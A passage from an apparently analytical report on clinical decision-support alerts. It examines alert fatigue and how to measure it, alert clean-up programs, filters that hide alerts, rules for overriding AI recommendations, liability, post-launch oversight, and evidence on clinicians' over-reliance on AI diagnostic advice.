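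Clinicians can ignore alerts without feeling tired of them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant said that staff did not rely on the alerts because they were ineffective, "so there's no fatigue involved there". Reducing the number of alerts would not be enough to fix this problem.

### How far this applies to AI alerts

The findings on overload should also apply to AI alerts, because a sepsis alert competes for attention with every drug warning and reminder on the same screen. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites an estimate of about 100 EHR alerts a day for a critical care patient. Fatigue from other alerts may therefore make clinicians less responsive to an AI alert.

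The findings on repeated drug alerts apply less well to AI alerts. A second warning about the same allergy usually adds no information, but a second sepsis alert may appear because the patient's score has risen. Override rates for drug alerts also do not predict those for an AI model, because the hospital can raise or lower the model's alert threshold.

The direct evidence is mixed. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, published in 2025, covers MedGuard, a machine learning tool that looks for mismatches between prescriptions and diagnoses. It raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of them. For MedAware, another machine learning tool, the figures on an inpatient ward were 0.4% and 43%. Most of the rule-based systems did worse. But the MedGuard study had no comparison group, and doctors could satisfy an alert by adding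 a missing diagnosis to the record, which is easier than reconsidering a drug. The low number of alerts may also have raised acceptance as much as their accuracy did.

Clinicians, especially doctors, have been less receptive to sepsis alerts. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes an earlier survey of 180 nurses and 107 other clinicians, mostly prescribers, about 362 sepsis early-warning alerts. Thirty percent of the nurses said an alert had led to a change in the patient's management, compared with 9% of the other clinicians. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* reports that many doctors in training find existing sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. By contrast, clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts. Clinicians evidently can still ignore alerts that use machine learning, and a single acceptance rate cannot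 show whether their attention to alerts is falling.

### Measuring fatigue

A hospital needs several measures because each one has innocent explanations when read alone.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What else could explain a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per clinician per shift | All alerts shown to one person, including drug warnings, divided by shifts worked | Covering for a colleague |
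| Alerts per 100 patients | Alerts divided by patients treated, times 100 | Sicker patients |
| Repeats per patient | Alerts of the same kind after the first, for the same patient and clinician | A patient who is getting worse |
| Time to dismissal | Median seconds between the alert appearing and the clinician closing it | The clinician already knew |
| Response rate by exposure | Share of alerts answered, compared between a clinician's light and heavy shifts | Less time for everything on heavy shifts |
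| Action within a set time | Share of true alerts followed within, say, an hour by an examination or a relevant order | Treatment that had already begun |

Counting alerts per 100 patients shows whether a rise in alerts comes from having more patients or from more alerts per patient. During the first wave of COVID-19, nurses at Michigan Medicine reported that sepsis alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable", although hospitals had fewer patients than usual, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

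Time to dismissal roughly indicates how much thought clinicians give an alert. The hospital medicine study cites a health system whose inpatient staff received 53,106 interruptive alerts a month and spent about 71 hours on them. That averages just under five seconds per alert, enough to recognize a familiar drug warning but not to review a chart for signs of sepsis. The 71 hours probably understate the time lost, because clinicians also need time to resume the interrupted task.

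Suppose two wards use the same sepsis alert, with the same PPV, and nurses on both dismiss 85% of alerts. The figures are invented:

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alerts dismissed | 85% | 85% |
| Alerts that were true (PPV) | 15% | 15% |
| Alerts of all kinds per nurse per shift | 6 | 30 |
| Sepsis alert repeats per flagged patient | 0.3 | 3 |
| Median time to dismissal | 25 seconds | 3 seconds |
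| Response rate on light shifts | 16% | 28% |
| Response rate on heavy shifts | 14% | 9% |
| True alerts followed by action within an hour | 80% | 27% |

Wards A and B have the same override rate, so that measure alone would not show how differently their nurses respond to alerts. Nurses on ward A are dismissing mostly false alerts. Nurses on ward B close alerts too fast to check anything, respond less often when they receive more alerts, and miss almost three-quarters of the true ones. Ward B needs fewer repeat alerts and probably fewer alerts of other kinds.

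Alert fatigue is a decline in responsiveness to alerts, so the hospital should start recording these measures in the first weeks after launch. It should also compare each nurse's results across shifts, because nurses who receive many alerts may differ in experience or patients from those who receive few.

A drop in the override rate after a hospital retires irrelevant alerts can also be misleading. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of drug interaction alerts before such a change and 86% after it. If the hospital had retired half of all the alerts, and pharmacists had been overriding every one of those, the rate would have fallen by exactly this much even if pharmacists were no more attentive. Instead of accepting 7 alerts out of 100, they would have accepted 7 out of 50. A better test is whether clinicians respond more often to the alerts that stayed the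 same.

### Removing and rewriting alerts

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville ran an alert clean-up called Clickbusters. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes two rounds in 2020, each lasting about three months. The hospital's 419 alerts appeared 488,425 times a week, and clinicians accepted them 1.5% of the time.

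The organizers first ranked groups of alerts by burden, which they calculated as the total number of times the alerts appeared plus ten times the number of interruptive alerts that clinicians overrode. The flu vaccine alerts scored 39,740 + 10 × 6,681 = 106,550. Volunteers, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists, then chose which alerts to review. They studied an alert's logic and history, read the medical evidence, looked at cases in which colleagues had overridden it, and wrote to the people who received it most. The clinicians responsible had to agree to any change before it was tested and its results were checked. The highest scorers won gift cards and a "golden mouse" trophy.

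The volunteers turned off 10 of the 84 alerts they reviewed, modified 42 and left 32 alone. These changes removed 71,227 alerts a week, or about 15%. A single unnecessary alert about chronic care management accounted for 40,813 of them, so the other 51 changes removed only about 6%. A hospital with little staff time should look first for unnecessary alerts that appear this often.

VUMC News' *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022) describes the 71,227 weekly alerts removed as interruptive, but only 42,982 alerts a week were interruptive before the program began. At least 28,000 of those removed must therefore have been passive, and these probably tired clinicians less. McCoy and colleagues report how many alerts the program removed, but not whether clinicians paid more attention to the rest. The program's leaders spent about 120 hours preparing it, and participants spent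 from two hours to more than 20.

Parkview Health, a health system in Indiana, has cut its interruptive alerts by roughly 25%, or more than 100,000 a month. In *Parkview's ACMIO Dr. Hasan Ahmad*, a SeamlessMD podcast interview, the physician who helps lead Parkview's information systems calls alert fatigue a governance problem. He says nobody gets into trouble over an alert that appears too often, but everyone imagines the worst case when someone proposes turning one off. The person who requested the alert has often left.

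Parkview gave one committee explicit authority to retire alerts. Ahmad recommends two owners for each alert, one responsible for whether it works technically and one for its intended clinical result. Each new alert has a definition of success and failure. Staff check it after 30 and 60 days and retire it if it is still not working at 90 days. Staff should review every alert at least once a year, and the most frequent ones every three to six months.

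Ahmad says that "nothing bad happened" after the cuts and takes this as a sign that the alerts had no effect. This is weak evidence, because few people would trace a missed diagnosis to an alert that no longer exists. He also considers a 1% action rate enough reason to remove an alert that appeared 94,000 times in six months, but that rate amounts to 940 actions. If those actions were vaccinations that would have happened anyway, the hospital can remove the alert. If some of them prevented a serious drug reaction, the hospital should try to narrow the alert before retiring it.

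### Severity tiers, passive display and routing

A system can display alerts that clinicians seldom need right away without interrupting them. Severity tiers do this by reserving interruptions for the most dangerous cases, but they do not guarantee that clinicians will respond to top-tier alerts. At Penda Health's clinics, visits with AI Consult at first ended with an unresolved red warning as often as visits without it.

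At Vanderbilt, clinicians accepted 9.1% of interruptive alerts before the clean-up, which implies that they accepted only about 0.8% of passive ones. The comparison exaggerates the effect of making an alert passive, since hospitals tend to reserve interruptions for more urgent matters and a passive alert may reappear every time someone opens the chart. Placing the information where the clinician will need it may help. One Clickbusters team, for example, replaced an interruptive alert about high blood pressure in children with a marker next to the blood pressure reading.

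A worklist is another way to avoid interruptions. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes PARADE, a tool that ranks patients by their risk of harm from drugs so that pharmacists can work through the list. A worklist suits risks that build up over days better than it suits sepsis, because a patient with sepsis near the bottom of the list may not be able to wait.

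Sending an alert to someone in another role helps if that person can use it. In the New York clinics, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, though they accepted only 0.9% of them. In the sepsis survey, nurses also reported more often that an alert had changed a patient's care. But a hospital that redirects alerts from doctors to nurses or a response team should measure fatigue in the new recipients.

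### Filters that hide alerts

Machine learning filters hide alerts that they predict clinicians would dismiss. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* describes a six-week live pilot of one such filter for shingles vaccination alerts. The number of alerts fell by 42.2%, while the number that clinicians interacted with each day stayed about the same. The interaction rate rose because there were fewer alerts, since the same number of interactions with 42% fewer alerts is a 73% higher rate. The rate gradually fell over the six weeks, so the filter may not have stopped clinicians' attention from fading.

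The researchers note that the kinds of clinicians who accepted the alerts did not change, and infer that the kinds of patients offered the vaccine did not change either. That does not follow, because the same clinicians could have offered it to fewer patients from a particular group. The researchers plan to check this in later studies.

The danger lies in what the filter learns from. Past dismissals record what clinicians did, including their mistakes. Suppose a sepsis alert has appeared 1,000 times, for 100 patients with sepsis and 900 without. Clinicians acted on most of the true alerts for patients with a fever but overlooked nearly all of those for patients without one:

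| | Fever | No fever |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alerts | 680 | 320 |
| Patients with sepsis | 80 | 20 |
| Alerts clinicians acted on, all true | 72 | 2 |

A filter that hides any type of alert with less than a 1% chance of a response would hide all 320 alerts for patients without a fever. This would cut the number of alerts by 32% and raise the response rate from 7.4% to 10.6%. However, it would also hide the alerts for 20 of the 100 sepsis cases, including 18 that clinicians had wrongly ignored. An evaluation based only on past responses would make the filter look safe, because it keeps 72 of the 74 alerts that clinicians acted on.

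The error would also be hard to correct. Once the alerts are hidden, clinicians can't respond to them, so the data for retraining will never show that they mattered. If the filter also uses each clinician's past responses, those who ignore the most alerts will see the fewest. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* similarly warns that filters that rely on users' responses may perpetuate poor clinical decisions.

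*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes going further and training clinical AI on overrides, as evidence of what clinicians prefer. A considered override can reflect information missing from the record, such as what the patient said at the bedside. An alert log may not distinguish these overrides from reflexive clicks, which carry no such information. A hospital would therefore need to remove fatigued responses from the data before training, which requires the measurements described above.

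Filters can use clinical facts instead of how often doctors dismiss an alert. The allergy study uses evidence that a patient has already taken a drug without a reaction, which is a reason to hide the alert. *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home* used the size and duration of abnormal readings. Removing measurement errors lowered the median from 74 alerts per patient per day to 67, and adding the clinical criteria lowered it to 5. These counts do not show whether any of the hidden alerts mattered, so such a filter also needs testing against patient outcomes.

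A hospital can also let software propose changes and leave the decision to people. In another Vanderbilt project, described in VUMC News' *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024), a model looked for patterns in past responses to alerts, such as users seldom accepting breast cancer screening alerts for hospice patients, and turned them into readable suggestions. Of 1,727 suggestions, 76 matched changes that staff later made by hand, and clinicians' answers in interviews supported another 20. Together, these 96 would have removed 9.3% of nearly 3 million alerts. Someone would have to read about 18 suggestions to find each good one, but because the suggestions are readable, a clinician would recognize a dangerous one, such as hiding sepsis alerts for patients without a fever.

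If a hospital does use an automatic filter, it should train the filter on diagnoses or reviewed charts and exempt the most serious alerts. Clinicians should regularly review a random sample of the alerts it hides. In the example, 100 hidden alerts would include about six patients with sepsis. The hospital could also show a small random share of the alerts the filter would hide, to keep learning how clinicians respond to them.

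## Setting rules for overriding a recommendation

Clinicians who disagree with an alert need to know whether they may override it, what they must record, and what should happen to the patient next. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, a 2026 study that developed a checklist for NHS providers, found that unclear escalation routes for disagreements between clinicians and AI were a recurrent problem. The study also applied the checklist to two deployments, at launch or at the start of a pilot. Data governance and purchasing were more complete than staff readiness, local validation, and rules for monitoring and stopping the tool. Two deployments are too few to show how common this pattern is.

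### What the rule has to settle

An override rule has to answer five questions. The answers below are illustrations for a sepsis alert.

| Question | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Who may override the alert? | The bedside nurse may record that she does not suspect an infection, but only a doctor may cancel tests or treatment already ordered |
| Must that person give a reason? | Yes, one choice from a short list, with free text optional |
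| When does the case need a second opinion? | When the nurse and doctor disagree, or when the score keeps rising after the override |
| What happens to the patient next? | A named nurse repeats the vital signs within an hour |
| Who reviews the pattern of overrides? | A doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist read a sample of cases every month |

Recording a reason for an override helps only if someone uses it. At the two Saudi hospitals where prescribers overrode 95% of medication alerts, 37.7% of the alerts had no documented reason, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons in the 23 studies that *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed. When a clinician chooses that reason, the software could create a monitoring task for a named person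 at a set time. The list of reasons should also let clinicians report that an alert is wrong, which can help analysts find a faulty input.

Second opinions take up clinicians' time. The example hospital, with 20,000 encounters a year, would get about 2,400 false sepsis alerts annually. If every override required a senior doctor's agreement, clinicians would need to have more than six conversations a day about patients without sepsis, and many would probably order the tests instead. It makes more sense to require a second opinion only when a wrong override could cause serious harm before anyone reassessed the patient.

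### Advice, compulsory responses and delegated actions

Clinicians can ignore ordinary advice, and the software takes no further step. A protocol can make a response compulsory. At Kaiser Permanente, for example, a remote nurse reviewed the chart after every alert, but the physician still decided on the treatment. Hospitals should keep rules that require a review separate from rules that require a treatment. If an alert is false, requiring someone to examine the patient within 30 minutes takes up a little staff time, but requiring antibiotics exposes the patient to a drug they may not need.

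Software can also force a response with a hard stop, which prevents the clinician from continuing until she changes the order or meets another condition. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts* cites findings that hard stops may reduce inappropriate overrides, but advises hospitals to use them judiciously. A hard stop on a false alert delays correct treatment, so every hard stop needs an emergency override that works immediately.

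Newer systems can prepare orders or start actions themselves. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, divide clinical AI into five levels, mainly according to whether a person authorizes each action. The work involved in an override increases with the level:

| Level | What the software does | What an override involves |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Provides information | Disregarding it |
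| A1 | Gives advice | Choosing something else |
| A2 | Prepares an order and waits for a clinician to authorize it for that patient | Declining or editing the order |
| A3 | Acts within set limits without authorization for each patient | Noticing the action and stopping or reversing it |
| A4 | Manages care over time and adapts | Suspending the system and taking over |

The level applies to a particular task and action within a workflow, so one product can have several levels. A sepsis model may be advisory when it displays a score but move up to A2 when it fills in an antibiotic order. The hospital then needs a separate override rule for the order, because a tired doctor can sign a completed order faster than she can write a different one.

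From A3 upward, a clinician may not learn of a wrong decision until after the software has carried it out. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls a similar arrangement "human-on-the-loop", in which staff review selected actions afterwards and the software passes uncertain cases to them. An override rule for such a system must state how quickly staff will review an action and whether they can still undo it, since a dose of medicine is harder to reverse than a canceled appointment. Liu and Liu consider greater autonomy optional and say that A1 or A2 may remain the right level. They offer their scheme to classify systems, and it does not show that any particular delegated action is safe.

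### When overriding improves accuracy

Suppose that an AI adviser is right in 90% of cases. Clinicians follow 95% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. When they reject right advice, they still make a correct decision 80% of the time, for example by choosing another suitable antibiotic. When they reject wrong advice, they find the correct answer 70% of the time. In 1,000 cases, the results are:

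| | Advice right | Advice wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Clinician follows the advice | 855 | 60 | 915 |
| Clinician rejects the advice | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Correct decisions after rejecting | 36 | 28 | 64 |
| All correct decisions | 891 | 28 | 919 |

Overrides correct 28 errors and introduce 9 new ones, so the joint accuracy is 91.9%, compared with 90% for the model alone. If clinicians followed all of the wrong advice but still rejected 5% of the right advice, they would correct no errors and still introduce 9. Their accuracy would be 89.1%, lower than the model's.

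The general condition for overrides to help is:

share of advice that is wrong × share of it rejected × share then correct > share of advice that is right × share of it rejected × share then wrong

Here the left side is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.028 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.009. As a model becomes more accurate, clinicians have fewer errors to correct and more chances to replace right advice with a wrong decision. If their habits stayed the same, their overrides would stop helping once the advice was right in about 96.6% of cases. Overrides would also lower accuracy with the 90% model if clinicians rejected 20% of its right advice instead of 5%. Clinicians would then replace right advice with a wrong decision in 36 of every 1,000 cases, and joint accuracy would fall to 89.2%.

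This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. The benefit in the example would disappear if a spoiled case did more than about three times as much harm as a corrected case prevented. A hospital should therefore weigh a missed case of sepsis differently from an unnecessary blood test. It also needs to know how accurate its clinicians are without advice, because a joint accuracy of 91.9% is no improvement if they would have reached 93% on their own.

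### What chart reviews have found

To judge real overrides, reviewers read patients' charts and decide whether each override was clinically justified. Nearly all of this evidence concerns medication alerts. The studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts* judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending partly on the type of alert:

| Alert type | Overrides judged appropriate |
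|---|---:|
| Drug allergy | 63.4% to 100% |
| Drug interaction | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Kidney function | 27% to 87.5% |
| Drug use in older patients | 14.3% to 57% |

Reviewers within each study agreed closely, with kappa values from 0.79 to 0.97. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. But reviewers who share criteria can agree closely even if the criteria are too strict or too lenient. Differences in the criteria and in the alerts themselves may explain part of the wide range for drug interactions.

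The share of overrides judged appropriate depends as much on the definition of "appropriate" as on who reviews them. In the example above, 40 of the 85 overrides rejected wrong advice, so an auditor who counts only these would call 47% appropriate. Another auditor might count every override that ended in a correct decision and report 75% from the same cases.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Reviewers judged 338 of 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks that included heart damage (26 overrides) and serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction (34 overrides), though the patients were not necessarily harmed. The sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates,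 so it does not show how well the average clinician in these practices handled the alerts.

Five of the 23 studies in the review looked for harm, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides. In six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, for example, pharmacists judged 81.6% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. The rate of harm was 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The reviewers who assessed harm did not know how the pharmacists had classified each override, which reduces the risk of bias. Still, 52 of the 56 harmful events were only possibly due to the drug, because illness in intensive care can cause the same symptoms.

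The Saudi results show why hospitals need to review their own overrides. Reviewers there judged overrides of drug allergy alerts inappropriate more often than overrides of any other alert type, but in the review, overrides of allergy alerts were among the most often appropriate. A hospital that followed the review's suggestion to cut allergy alerts first could remove warnings its own prescribers need.

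Much less evidence exists for AI decision support. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* included 50 studies, four of which reported override rates, ranging from 12% to 38%. These rates are lower than those for most medication alerts, but they do not show whether the clinicians were right to override. In an earlier evaluation of MedGuard, the machine learning tool that checks prescriptions, doctors overrode 545 of 1,409 alerts. Reviewers compared the orders with standard drug references and judged only 2.2% of the overrides appropriate. This suggests that people can be too ready to dismiss an accurate tool. However, drug references contain nothing about the individual patient, so the reviewers may have missed good reasons for some overrides.

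### Acceptance rates and audits

A manager who sees a high override rate may want to set a target for acceptance. The target would reward clinicians for following wrong advice as well as right advice. Here is the same 90% accurate adviser with three groups of clinicians, who are equally good at finding the correct answer once they reject its advice:

| | Original group | Under pressure to accept | Better at spotting errors |
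|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right advice followed | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Wrong advice followed | 60% | 88% | 24% |
| Acceptance rate | 91.5% | 97.0% | 91.5% |
| Joint accuracy | 91.9% | 90.5% | 95.1% |

The group with the highest acceptance rate makes the most errors. The other two groups have identical acceptance rates, yet one makes 32 more correct decisions per 1,000 cases. The intensive care study shows how misleading the rate can be in practice. Clinicians there overrode only 2.3% of alerts about unsuitable drugs for older patients, which would have looked excellent to a manager, but reviewers judged just 14.3% of those overrides appropriate. The 14.3% is imprecise because there were only about 20 such overrides.

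An audit should therefore cover accepted advice too. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* examined 382 alerts, 200 that physicians had overridden and 182 that they had not. Only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant, so at least 154 of the 182 alerts that physicians did not override were irrelevant. A review limited to overrides would have missed them. The researchers chose 20 medications because physicians often overrode their alerts, so the share of relevant alerts across the whole system was probably higher.

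A simple random sample does not work well if overrides are rare. In the original example, 100 randomly chosen recommendations would include only eight or nine overrides. The hospital could instead review all 85 overrides and a random 100 of the 915 accepted recommendations. If 7 of the 100 accepted recommendations were wrong, the best estimate would be that clinicians accepted 64 wrong recommendations in total, although the true number could be from about 30 to 125.

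Sampling overrides by clinician can also help. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* sampled 200 overrides from the clinicians who overrode most often and 100 from the rest. The reviewers did not know any individual's override rate. This design shows the frequent overriders' behavior more clearly, but the results need weighting before they can describe the whole clinic. If 20% of the frequent group's overrides and 50% of the others were appropriate, the raw figure for the 300 cases would be 30%. If the frequent group made only 40% of all overrides, the weighted figure would be 38%.

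Reviewers should first decide from the chart what the patient needed, using only information available at the time, because knowing the outcome could influence their judgment. They should then look at the advice and the clinician's response, and sort the cases by whether the advice was right and whether the clinician accepted it. Rejections of right advice may point to a poor display or missing training, and rejections of wrong advice can reveal information the model lacks. Acceptance of wrong advice is the main sign of over-reliance.

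Some cases should be reviewed before the monthly sample. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) advises institutions to define what counts as an AI-related safety event, set up internal processes for reporting and investigating these events, and give frontline staff a way to flag worrying output. A nurse who nearly followed dangerous advice could then report it, even though the patient was unharmed and the log shows an ordinary override.

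### Pressure to comply

A rule can allow overrides and still discourage them. If accepting a recommendation takes one click but rejecting it takes a reason, a note and a call to a senior doctor, clinicians have an incentive to accept, especially late in a busy shift. BMJ Future Health (2026) points out that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output, and that this adds work for people who already have little time or attention to spare. Hospitals can reduce the imbalance by keeping the list of override reasons short and occasionally asking clinicians to explain why they accepted high-risk advice.

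Managers can also create pressure when they follow up with individual clinicians. During Penda Health's rollout of AI Consult, managers tracked how each clinician used the tool. A clinician who knows that her manager counts unresolved warnings has a reason to resolve even the incorrect ones. Managers should discuss the audited cases with her and leave the raw count out of her appraisal.

Nurses may find it harder than doctors to depart from a recommendation because they usually have less authority over treatment. In Hagland's interview, the nursing leader Brad Goettl also worries that nurses have no role in governing the tools they are given, and that some companies developing language models employ physicians but no nurses. A nurse on the committee that writes the override rule could object, for instance, to requiring nurses to explain every alert they dismiss during a medication round.

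Hospitals nevertheless have good reasons to standardize the response. Without a protocol, the patient's treatment depends on who is on duty and how confident they feel. A junior nurse who must persuade a skeptical doctor is in a stronger position if hospital policy requires an examination at that score. Standard responses also make it easier to measure an alert's effect, as in the MetroHealth trial.

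These arguments are stronger for quick assessments than for treatment. A patient with heart failure may not tolerate the usual volume of fluid for sepsis, so giving less may be good medicine. The hospital can require the examination but let the doctor depart from the treatment steps with a short explanation, which the auditors can check later.

### Liability for following or rejecting advice

A clinician can harm a patient by following wrong advice or by rejecting right advice. In both cases, the software's log may record the recommendation, the time and the clinician's response. After a patient has died of sepsis, a dismissed alert can look like obvious negligence, because that patient's record doesn't show the many similar alerts that were false. Reviewers can judge the decision more fairly if they know the alert's positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) and what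 the clinician found at the bedside.

Fear of blame for dismissing alerts could make care worse. In the original example, clinicians make 60 errors per 1,000 cases by following wrong advice and 9 by rejecting right advice. If they accepted every recommendation to protect themselves, they would avoid those 9 errors but would no longer catch the 28 model errors they currently correct.

*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA), in a brief, argues for sharing responsibility by assigning separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organizations. The position is sensible because a bedside doctor cannot inspect the training data or change the alert threshold. It also serves the interests of the AMA's members, and it does not bind courts or juries.

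Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, separates legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. One wrong override can raise several of these issues. A court may ask whether the doctor's care was negligent and caused the harm, while her professional body reviews her conduct. The hospital has to ask whether it set a suitable threshold and told staff how often the model fails. Its own faults may be serious even if the doctor acted reasonably. Agyei proposes a framework that assigns such duties across a system's life, including investigating incidents and informing patients, but stresses that the law does not currently impose all of them.

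If the hospital's policy says that clinicians "must" give the recommended treatment, a lawyer in a dispute can cite any departure as a breach of the hospital's own standard. A policy that requires an assessment and explicitly permits justified departures describes good practice more accurately. The hospital's lawyers and insurer should review the policy before launch, and clinicians should know whether their insurance covers the way they are expected to use the tool.

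### Clinician oversight after launch

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found none that described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight, though nearly all of the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil does not name the review or its authors, so readers cannot check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as a formal mechanism.

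He concludes that human oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live, but this finding doesn't support so strong a claim. A study may end soon after launch, or a paper about accuracy may leave out a monthly committee meeting. In *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of 37 studies of how clinical staff take part in designing such tools, Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026) recorded missing details as "not reported" instead of absent, because publications often describe only part of a project. Even if the 12 papers were complete and representative of all deployments, finding no such mechanism in any of them would be compatible with up to about a quarter of deployments having one.

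In the national survey of US hospitals, most of those with predictive AI said they had evaluated at least some models after launch. This does not contradict the review, because a hospital can monitor performance without clinician oversight. For example, a data analyst can recalculate a model's AUROC every month without any clinician reading a case.

The missing descriptions may partly reflect gaps in official and academic guidance. Evans (2026) examined 32 publications with frameworks for developing and evaluating data-based decision support. Nine had no recommendations about involving health care professionals. The other 23 had recommendations covering most stages of the work, but none for surveillance after launch. A project team could therefore follow all of these frameworks without having clinicians review overrides.

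## Detecting and limiting over-reliance

An audit can find cases in which a clinician accepted wrong advice, but it cannot show whether she would have made the same mistake without the advice. It also does not detect when a clinician misses something because the system did not flag it, or loses skill over months of use and does worse when the system is off. Each of these forms of over-reliance needs its own test, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

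### How to measure over-reliance

| Problem | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting wrong advice | How often clinicians make the same error as the system | The same cases without advice |
| Missing what the system did not flag | Sensitivity for cases the system missed | The same cases without the system |
| Losing skill | Accuracy without the system after months of use | Accuracy before the system arrived, ideally also among clinicians who never used it |

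*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes two related risks. In "never-skilling", trainees do not develop an ability because the AI does the work that would have taught them. In "mis-skilling", clinicians learn the AI's mistakes.

An experiment to measure over-reliance must include some wrong advice, because if the software's advice is always right, a doctor who copies it scores as well as one who checks it. The experiment also needs a comparison with doctors working without the software, because cases that mislead the software often mislead doctors too, and they may have made the same errors without it.

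In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. An AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses, which the doctors could see only in some randomly chosen consultations. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors made the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations where they could see it and 38.8% where they could not. The 55.8% figure alone would therefore overstate how often doctors copied the AI's error. The best estimate of the AI's effect is the difference of 17 percentage points, and even that could be due to chance.

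Overall, the doctors' three leading diagnoses included the correct one more often when they could see the assistant's advice (74.6% of consultations) than when they could not (62.3%). The cases were deliberately difficult and the doctors could not look anything up, so the benefit may be smaller in ordinary practice. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

### Accepting wrong advice

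The main randomized trial of faulty language-model advice, by Qazi and colleagues, took place in Pakistan from June to August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (written descriptions of invented patients). All had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to check their output. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

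Doctors with error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with faulty advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors with faulty advice also made the correct first-choice diagnosis in fewer cases (76.1%, compared with 90.5%). According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in each group voluntarily consulted the model.

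The trial had no unaided group, so the 14-point difference may combine two effects. Wrong advice may have misled some doctors, which is over-reliance, but correct advice may also have raised the other group's scores above what those doctors would have achieved alone.

The effect on the average score also depends on how often the adviser is wrong. If the whole 14-point difference came from the three faulty recommendations, each one lowered the score on its case by about 28 points. An adviser that was wrong in 5% of cases would then lower the average score by about 1.4 points.

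An older experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, had similar limits. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it was. The researchers had invented the suggestions but presented them as the output of a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, giving the correct rating for 45.5% of mammograms, compared with 82.3% when it was right. The drop was larger for inexperienced radiologists, from 79.7% to 19.8%.

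Doctors may follow wrong advice from a person as readily as from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes an experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Some apparent over-reliance on AI may therefore be ordinary deference to advice when a case is uncertain.

Vignettes resemble the part of clinical work in which a doctor reads a summary and decides what to do next. Participants cannot check a doubtful suggestion by examining the patient again or asking a colleague, as they could in a hospital. They also do not face the interruptions and night shifts that make checking harder, and no patient is harmed if they answer wrongly. Participants who notice errors in a third or half of the cases may become more suspicious of the AI than they would be of a product that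 is usually right. These differences could bias the results in either direction, so the experiments are better evidence that doctors can be misled than of how often this happens in hospitals.

Evidence from real care is mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial with real patients in which an automated classifier could barely distinguish notes written by doctors with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. The notes also did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This suggests that doctors did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but comparing whole sets of notes could easily miss a few dangerous errors.

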